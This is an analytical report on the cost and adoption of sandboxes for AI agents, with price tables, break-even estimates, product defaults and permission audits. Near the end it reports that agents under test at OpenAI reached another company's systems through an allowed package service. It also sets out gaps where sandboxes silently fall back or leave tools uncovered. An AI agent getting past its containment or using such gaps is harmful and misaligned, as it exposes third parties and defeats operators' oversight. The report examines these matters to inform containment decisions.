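CPU prices have stayed flat on some price lists but risen on others. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a memory shortage has tripled the cost of CPU servers with a lot of memory. The German hosting company Hetzner has passed such increases on to its customers. Its cloud server prices rose in June 2026 by an average of 99% in Germany and 158% in the United States, according to heise online's *Up to 200 percent*. Its AX102 dedicated server had already gone from €107.30 to €122.30 a month in April (webhosting.today, 2026). Hetzner has listed the AX102-1 at €257.30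 a month since June, though the two versions may not have identical parts.

AWS may be absorbing the increase. In ITPro's article on GPU capacity, *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*, an AWS spokesperson refers to a commitment not to raise fixed prices. Operators who buy servers have no such protection, so their sandbox share could grow faster than the comparison with Fargate suggests.

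### A thousand agents for an hour

Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents at once for an hour, each with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. On average, each agent uses 10% of its processor capacity and 2 GB of its memory.

On E2B, the hour costs $331. Fargate also charges for the resources the customer requests. At the x86 rates in AWS's pricing examples, the same hour costs $197, or $158 on Arm processors. Fargate starts charging when the image download begins, so a 17-second download adds about 3.5% to the price of an eight-minute task.

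For rented servers, the example uses the machine type on which Li and colleagues tested TideSand. It costs $2.32 an hour according to Vantage's *c7g.metal* and to Holori's *AWS c7g.metal Price* as of 30 August 2026. With 56 cores and 112 GB available for sandboxes, as in those tests, each server holds 14 agents at full reservation, so a thousand agents need 72 servers, which cost $167 an hour in total. That is more than Fargate charges on Arm, so renting servers saves money in this example only if the operator also oversubscribes them.

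With an oversubscription gain of 4, near the low end of TideSand's results, each server holds 56 agents. Each agent gets an average of one core and 2 GB of memory, and the cores are busy 40% of the time. Eighteen servers are enough, for a total of $42 an hour. The 2 GB average leaves no spare memory, so the host would have to swap out waiting agents whenever several needed more at once.

The prices of managed services vary widely. In May 2026, Northflank advertised $0.01667 per processor-hour and $0.00833 per GB-hour. At those rates, the hour would cost $133 if Northflank charges for allocated resources, as E2B does. Modal charges for actual use, at three times its ordinary container rates. It adds this surcharge to anything it promises not to interrupt, so the surcharge isn't a price for isolation.

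### How utilisation changes the ranking

The table repeats the calculation for busier agents. For the oversubscribed servers, average processor use is capped at 50%, the level at which overloads were rare in the earlier example of 80 agents on one host.

| Where the agents run | What the customer pays for | CPUs 10% busy | 25% busy | 50% busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers, oversubscribed | Whole servers | $42 | $84 | $167 |
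| Modal | CPU and memory used | $76 | $119 | $190 |
| Northflank | Allocation | $133 | $133 | $133 |
| Fargate, Arm | Allocation | $158 | $158 | $158 |
| Rented servers, reserved | Whole servers | $167 | $167 | $167 |
| Fargate, x86 | Allocation | $197 | $197 | $197 |
| Vercel | CPU used, memory allocated | $221 | $298 | $426 |
| E2B | Allocation | $331 | $331 | $331 |

When processors are 10% busy, the oversubscribed servers cost about an eighth as much as E2B. At 50%, they have no advantage over reserved servers, and Northflank is cheapest. Vercel becomes more expensive than E2B above about 32%. Modal's figures depend on agents being able to borrow processors and memory when they need them. An agent that needs all four processors guaranteed, for example to time a program accurately, would probably have to reserve and pay for them.

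Idle hours also raise the cost per task, because servers on monthly contracts cost the same whether or not agents are running. If the organisation pays for its 18 servers around the clock but uses them for eight hours a day, each useful hour costs $125 instead of $42, which makes Modal cheaper. The operator can avoid this by renting cloud servers and returning them every evening, as long as the capacity is available again in the morning.

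Discounts can change the order again. Vantage lists the same server at $0.782 an hour on the spot market, where AWS sells spare capacity that it can take back, and at $1.02 with a three-year commitment. At those prices, the 18 servers would cost $14 or $18 an hour. AWS offers up to 70% off Fargate for work that can tolerate interruption, which could bring the x86 price down to $59. AWS gives two minutes' warning before an interruption, so an agent halfway through a long task would lose its work unless the operator could save the sandbox in that time.

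List prices also leave out limits on how many sandboxes a customer can run at once. E2B's $150-a-month plan includes 100 and can expand to 1,100 at extra cost. Modal's cheapest plan allows 250 containers, so 1,000 agents need the plan that costs $250 a month. Vercel permits 10,000 sandboxes but limits how fast a team can start them. A team that has been idle can allocate 150 processors in the first minute, and this per-minute limit rises by 500 every minute after that. Allocating the 4,000 processors in this example would take more than four minutes.

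### Buying or building

The cheapest row in the table leaves out the cost of the people who would have to build and run the system. They would need to provide the scheduling, identity, storage and monitoring services described for DeepSeek's cluster, and the software that oversubscribes each server. Stolarz (2026), in *Now available*, advertises a managed service from the software-build company Depot by saying that customers don't have to deploy a worker program, keep a virtual machine warm or patch an image.

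AWS sells one part of this work for a published price. In an example in its *Amazon ECS Pricing*, four kinds of server cost $1.434 an hour, and AWS charges another $0.172, or 12%, to create, patch and scale them. On the 18 oversubscribed servers, the same percentage would be $5 an hour, or about $44,000 a year if they ran continuously. The fee doesn't cover controlling individual tool calls or handling credentials, which the operator's own engineers would still have to do.

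Suppose an engineer costs $250,000 a year, and buying a service requires no additional staff. The table shows how many hours a year the 1,000 agents must run, at 10% processor use, before the oversubscribed servers become cheaper than each alternative.

| Alternative | Saving per hour before staff | Break-even with one engineer | Break-even with three engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | $289 | 860 hours | 2,600 hours |
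| Fargate, x86 | $156 | 1,600 hours | 4,800 hours |
| Northflank | $92 | 2,700 hours | 8,200 hours |
| Modal | $35 | 7,200 hours | 21,600 hours |

Three engineers could never pay for themselves against Modal with only 1,000 agents, because a year has just 8,760 hours. With 3,000 agents, they would break even after 7,200 hours. Agents that run eight hours a day, 250 days a year, reach 2,000 hours. At 2,000 hours, building is worthwhile compared with E2B or Fargate if it takes one engineer, but not if it takes three.

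One engineer is an optimistic estimate for a service that has to run at night and stay secure while that engineer is on holiday. A company that already has a team running Kubernetes may need only part of another salary, because it already pays most of the staff cost. Large customers can also negotiate with E2B and Modal, which both offer custom prices to enterprises, and a discount raises every break-even point.

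### Isolation and execution

Most of these costs would remain if nobody isolated the agents. Tests need processors and memory wherever they run, and a rented virtual machine costs money while the model generates output, even if the agent works on it without a sandbox. Running commands on a developer's own laptop adds almost nothing to the bill because someone has already paid for the computer. Moving that agent to a cloud sandbox adds a charge, but nearly all of it is for the remote computer rather than the isolation.

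Execution alone can be expensive. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections for vector-boson production at finite transverse momentum* (2026) describes a two-month physics project done with AI agents, in which checking the results numerically took 410,000 core-hours. At cloud prices of $0.014 to $0.045 per core-hour, that would cost roughly $6,000 to $20,000, comparable to the project's entire model budget. Running the calculation without a sandbox would take about as many core-hours.

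The next table divides up the eight-minute task at E2B's rates, using the overheads measured for the different isolation mechanisms.

| Part of the cost | Would an unsandboxed agent on a rented machine pay it? | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands for two minutes | Yes | 1.1 cents |
| Holding the machine for six minutes while the model generates | Yes | 3.3 cents |
| Tools running 30% slower, as they might in gVisor | No | 0.2 to 0.3 cents |
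| Starting one Docker container | No | 0.002 cents |
| 131 MB of extra memory for a full virtual machine | No, unless the rented machine is itself a virtual one | 0.03 cents |

In this example, isolation therefore adds about 4 to 7% to computing costs when it slows tools by 30%, and under 1% when it does not slow them. The percentage is higher for tasks that spend more of their time running tools.

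Overhead takes up a larger share of each agent's memory when the operator oversubscribes the server. The 131 MB is 1.6% of an 8 GB reservation but 6.4% of the 2 GB each agent gets when 56 share a server. Containers need much less. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, 512 containers used about 100 GB, or 5% of the server's memory. That figure includes the agents' own programs, so isolation accounts for only part of it.

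Staff time can cost far more than the computing. In the earlier example, a company with 100 repositories spent 400 hours a year keeping their sandbox environments working, which comes to $50,000 at $125 an hour. If its agents complete 100,000 eight-minute tasks a year, the upkeep costs 50 cents per task, while E2B charges about 4.4 cents per task for the sandboxes. With 10 million tasks a year on the same repositories, the upkeep would be half a cent per task. Some of the upkeep, such as fixing broken dependencies, would be necessary on any remote machine, but maintaining allowlists and credential proxies is a cost of isolation.

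Permission prompts don't become cheaper with volume in this way. If a task needs one minute of a person's time for approvals, as in the first section's example, that minute costs about $2 at the same hourly rate, nearly 50 times as much as the task's sandbox.

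## How cost affects whether containment is used

Isolation itself usually adds only a few per cent to the cost of running an agent on a rented machine, yet many agents run with weak isolation or none. Cost is part of the reason. Some operators of large training systems have chosen lighter sandboxes so they can run more of them. For individual developers, time spent on set-up and broken tools matters far more than processor time or memory. The best evidence comes from operators who explain their own decisions. Product defaults show what vendors chose but seldom why, and there is almost no direct data on what users do.

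### Operators who explain their choice

The clearest case of cost weakening isolation is in Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which describes an agent that operates phones, desktops and websites. For phone tasks, the team started from MobileWorld, an environment that ran Android in emulators using KVM, Linux's virtualisation layer. The team considered these emulators a "scaling bottleneck" and rebuilt the environment with redroid, which runs Android in a container on the host's kernel. This change removed the barrier that a virtual machine puts between an attacker and the host.

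The team gives no figures for memory, start-up time or price, but says the new version runs on ordinary container hosts, without nested virtualisation. Finding enough suitable machines may therefore have been as much of a difficulty as paying for them. The platform supports up to 10,000 environments at once, including those for desktop, web and search tasks, but the team doesn't say how many run Android.

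The Linux desktop that Zhou and colleagues tested, another graphical system, used 3.8 GB of memory when idle in a virtual machine and 0.6 GB in a container. Ten thousand idle desktops would therefore need 38 TB in virtual machines or 6 TB in containers. With 1.6 TB per server, the average at DeepSeek, the virtual machines would need 24 servers and the containers four. If Android behaves similarly, the saving is large enough to influence a training team's decision.

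The Qwen team kept virtual machines for its desktop tasks, in which the agent can run any shell command. It may have wanted the stronger boundary, or just kept the virtual machine that came with the OSWorld benchmark. Zhou and colleagues moved the same benchmark's desktop into a container, so the workload alone doesn't determine the choice between a virtual machine and a container.

The Qwen team also has more than 100 real phones, and several agents can use one phone at the same time, each with its own virtual display. The team says it does this to run more sessions without buying proportionally more phones. Agents that share a phone are less isolated than agents that each have their own, so this is another case where the price of hardware reduced isolation.

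In July 2026, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued for the opposite choice in a talk on the company's sandboxes, reported by the technology news site The Stack. He acknowledged that running commands directly on the host performs best, but preferred microVMs to both containers and gVisor because they give each sandbox its own kernel. "System tricks can cover performance issues, but they cannot hide security breaches," he said. OpenAI may not use microVMs for every product. According to its manual, the cloud version of Codex runs in isolated containers, though these could be inside virtual machines.

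Other operators fall between these positions. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs on cheaper machines than microVMs would need, and DeepSeek reserves its more expensive mechanisms for riskier or more demanding work. Cost affected which boundary each chose, but neither cited it as a reason to have none.

### Agents that come without a sandbox

Some developers of coding agents have left out the sandbox. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven agents as of July 2026. Codex and Google's Gemini CLI had their own operating-system sandboxes, and Claude Code had an optional one. Hermes, OpenCode, Pi and Mistral Vibe had none built in.

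A lack of programming time doesn't fully explain why Hermes and OpenCode have no sandbox. A sandbox that works on several operating systems takes thousands of lines of code, which could plausibly deter a small project, but these two are among the largest of the eleven. Their developers also put substantial work into permissions instead of isolation. The Hermes developers wrote a 3,200-line module that checks commands against rules, and the OpenCode developers wrote a system that parses each shell command to work out what it would touch.

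Pi's developers give a security reason for not building in a sandbox, arguing in the documentation that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". Pi's tools therefore run with the user's full rights, and users who want isolation can add it through an extension. One extension uses sandbox software that Anthropic publishes for anyone to reuse, which also makes programming cost a weaker explanation for leaving a sandbox out. Hermes similarly lets users run its commands in a container or another separate environment. An agent without a built-in sandbox may still run in isolation if the user sets that up.

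These explanations are inferences from code, except the one for Pi. Barbaste and colleagues compared how the agents work but did not ask their developers why they made each choice.

### What the leading products do by default

Defaults matter because many users never change them. The table covers shell commands, the main way an agent runs other programs.

| Product | Sandbox for shell commands | Main exceptions |
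|---|---|---|
| Codex, on the user's computer | On by default, with no network access and writes limited mostly to the project | Commands approved to run outside it |
| Cursor | On by default | Calls on the user's allowlist, and commands that can't run in the sandbox |
| Claude Code, on the user's computer | Off by default | When on, excluded commands and approved retries |
| Codex and Claude Code in the cloud | The whole session runs in an isolated environment | Services the environment is allowed to reach |
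| OpenCode, Pi, Hermes, Mistral Vibe | None built in | Any isolation depends on the user |

Codex and Claude Code both use Seatbelt for sandboxing on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, so their overhead should be similar. Yet OpenAI turns its sandbox on by default and Anthropic leaves its own off, so something other than computing overhead must explain the difference. It could be how many broken commands each company will tolerate for new users, or how much it relies on other safeguards. Anthropic, for example, now starts Claude Code's terminal sessions in auto mode.

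A user can also believe a sandbox is on when it isn't. According to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's guide, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox if it can't start because a package is missing or the system doesn't support it. A setting makes the program stop instead. The default avoids a failed session but leaves users without the sandbox they asked for.

Even a working sandbox may cover only part of the agent. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't cover file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that users attach to events in a session). According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, it also excludes most commands that a user types directly into the session. In the code editor Zed, the agent's sandbox covers only the terminal and the tool that fetches web pages.

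Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed, and that one in seven of those developers had a security finding related to it. Snyk sells security software, and its figures cover users of many coding tools. They don't show how many of the servers run outside a sandbox.

Claude Code users can close most of these gaps by running the whole program inside Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. The runtime is free to download and takes few resources to run, but setting it up takes more work than typing `/sandbox`. Although Anthropic rates the set-up effort as low, the user has to list every directory and domain the program needs, and the configuration format may still change.

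### How many people run agents unsandboxed

There is no good published figure for how much cost discourages the use of containment. The available studies measure related things, and most have samples that could overstate or understate the problem.

| Source | Sample | What it measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard, a security company | 18,470 Claude Code settings files | Standing permission rules | Files that most developers keep private |
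| Snyk, a security company | Nearly 10,000 developer environments | Installed tools and MCP servers | No measure of sandbox use |
| Salerno and colleagues, university researchers | 107 software practitioners | Self-reported habits | Recruitment through contacts and social media |
| OpenAI | 10,000 actions by its own staff's agents | Share of actions inside the sandbox | A company that requires its staff to use one |

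The largest audit of permissions, UpGuard (2026), examined permission files from public GitHub repositories. Of these, 22.2% let Claude Code delete files with any `rm` command, 21.3% allowed any download or upload with `curl`, and 14.5% allowed any Python program. Only 1.1% contained a rule that denied anything.

These figures show that broad permissions are common in the sample, but not that the agents ran unconfined. A rule that allows any `rm` command does little harm in a disposable container. The settings file is meant to stay on the developer's own machine, so people who publish it may be less careful than average or working on hobby projects. UpGuard also treats each file as one user, although a person with five projects can have five files.

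UpGuard concludes that many developers put convenience before security. The way users add permission rules supports a milder version of that conclusion. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to add a rule, which may cover the command with any arguments. Accepting it takes one click and prevents many later prompts. Users probably accept such rules more to avoid interruptions than because they have carefully decided to trust the agent.

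A new audit of UpGuard's data could count the projects that have Claude Code's sandbox turned on. This would take little extra work, because the sandbox panel saves its setting in the file UpGuard collected, `.claude/settings.local.json`. The count would be too low, since it would miss people who turn the sandbox on for all their projects or run Claude Code in a container. It would still be the first large measurement of sandbox use from outside a vendor.

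In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and three of the 18 people they interviewed pay less attention to requests there. Isolation therefore saves attention, as its supporters claim, but this is risky if the user doesn't know that some of the agent's tools run outside the sandbox.

### Does cost deter people?

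Some argue that people avoid sandboxes because they take time to set up, break tools, and reduce the number of agents that fit on a machine. The usual reply is that a sandbox starts quickly and makes up for the overhead by removing interruptions. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex can keep working without confirmation as long as a task stays inside the sandbox's boundary.

#### Computing cost

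Computing overhead does little to explain why a developer running a few agents would skip containment. A process sandbox adds only a fraction of a second to a typical task. Anthropic says its own sandbox has minimal overhead, though some file operations are slightly slower. In the earlier example of rented machines, isolation made up at most about 7% of the computing bill.

Density matters only when running thousands of sandboxes, and then mostly for full virtual machines. That is consistent with the Qwen team's decision, but it can't explain why a developer running one agent on a laptop leaves the sandbox off.

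#### Set-up and interruptions

Set-up effort depends on the operating system. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox needs no extra software. On Linux, the user installs two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a security profile for bubblewrap to work. On Windows, the sandbox needs WSL2. Cursor's *Terminal* lists a similar requirement for Windows and a fairly recent kernel for Linux.

Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on how many prompts the sandbox removes. Suppose an agent in manual mode causes 20 prompts an hour and each takes 15 seconds to answer. If a sandbox removes 84% of them, the figure from Anthropic's internal use, it saves 4.2 minutes per hour of agent work. If only one prompt an hour remains in auto mode, the same percentage saves about 13 seconds per hour.

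The table shows how long an agent must work before the time saved equals the setup time. The second row is for a repository that needs its own environment and uses the earlier estimate of three hours to configure it and four hours of upkeep in the first year.

| Work required | Break-even in manual mode | Break-even in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to install a built-in sandbox | 3.6 hours | 71 hours |
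| 7 hours to prepare and maintain a repository's environment | 100 hours | 2,000 hours |

In manual mode, the claim that sandboxing saves more time than it takes to install holds up well. A developer who uses an agent every day would recover the installation time within a week, even if the true reduction in prompts were half as large as reported. Auto mode removes most of that benefit, because the developer already gets few interruptions without a sandbox. The remaining reason to install one is protection, which a developer notices only when something goes wrong.

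Auto mode may have reduced people's everyday incentive to use a sandbox while leaving much of the security need for one. Anthropic describes auto mode's classifier as a check on each action, not an isolation boundary, and still recommends a boundary for unattended work.

#### Broken tools

The break-even times leave out commands that fail because of the sandbox. Half an hour spent on one broken build cancels the time saved by fewer prompts over about seven hours of agent work in manual mode, or 143 hours in auto mode.

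Cursor describes compatibility as the hard part of designing its sandbox. Many terminal commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic tests and builds, and a naive sandbox would block them. Cursor considered four approaches on macOS, including Apple's App Sandbox, which would have required the company to sign every program an agent might run.

Claude Code has similar problems. Its sandbox can't run Docker or watchman, a program that some JavaScript tests use to detect changed files. In WSL2, sandboxed commands can't start Windows programs. Anthropic suggests excluding all of these commands from the sandbox, so they run without its protection. Codex's sandbox may fail inside a Docker container. When it does, OpenAI advises users to turn the sandbox off and rely on the container, but warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

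The most plausible reasons individual developers avoid containment are compatibility problems and the effort it takes. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from vendors' accounts of what breaks and from estimates of the time involved. Nobody has asked a representative group of developers why they turned a sandbox off, or whether they knew they had one.

### What could change the balance

Managed services remove much of the set-up. Anthropic rates the set-up effort for its cloud sessions as "none", although users need a subscription and usually a connected GitHub account. Users also have to configure each repository that needs private packages or internal services.

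Vendors are also building isolation into other products. OpenAI has added sandbox support to its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Docker's packaged sandbox runs Cursor's agent without approval prompts by default, so users who accept the sandbox's limits are interrupted less. But it doesn't copy their personal Cursor settings from the host, so they still have some configuration to do.

Employers can take the decision away from individual developers, as OpenAI does with its own staff. With Claude Code, an organisation can enforce the built-in shell sandbox through central settings. Claude Code can't force people to run it in a container or virtual machine, so the organisation needs device-management software to stop them from running it anywhere else. The shell sandbox is therefore the easiest boundary to require, but it doesn't cover file tools or MCP servers.

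Customers and auditors could have a similar effect. Anthropic recommends a virtual machine where a security policy requires a separate kernel, or where no lighter option meets a company's compliance requirements. Such a company can't choose a lighter sandbox to reduce overhead, because it would fail the audit. There is little public evidence of how often this happens.

#### The cost of incidents

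Serious incidents show the harm weak containment can cause, but they don't always show that an operator needed a stronger sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents being tested had reached another company's systems. According to The Stack, they got out through a flaw in an internal service that their sandboxes were deliberately allowed to use to download packages. A stronger boundary around each sandbox would not have closed that route.

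Jason Keirstead, the technology chief of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need such a connection. He suggested that people or separate agents could fetch packages and put them in a read-only location. This would be safer, but agents could no longer install what they need themselves, and someone would have to run the replacement service. He also criticised the apparent lack of monitoring. Better containment here would mainly require more engineering and supervision, with little extra processor time.

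Kingscote (2026), a security engineer, writes in *Sandboxing and AI* that a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a developer's computer, while tests of hacking ability need a system of network controls, monitoring and rules that can change during a run. Kingscote expects operators with such needs to build their own. The low price of a single sandbox is a poor guide to the cost of that work.

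#### Official scrutiny

By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Possible fines are large compared with the computing cost of isolation. The Next Web reported in August that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Running 10,000 agents all year at E2B's list prices would cost about $29 million. If isolation made up 7% of that, it would cost about $2 million, and the maximum fine would be at least seven times that amount. A provider that expected a fine for poor containment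 would have a strong reason to pay for better isolation.

The threat is still uncertain because some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, and the Commission has not yet established how much containment it expects. These powers apply to companies that provide general-purpose models, so they put no direct pressure on a software company that runs someone else's agent on its developers' laptops, where the sandbox may still be optional.
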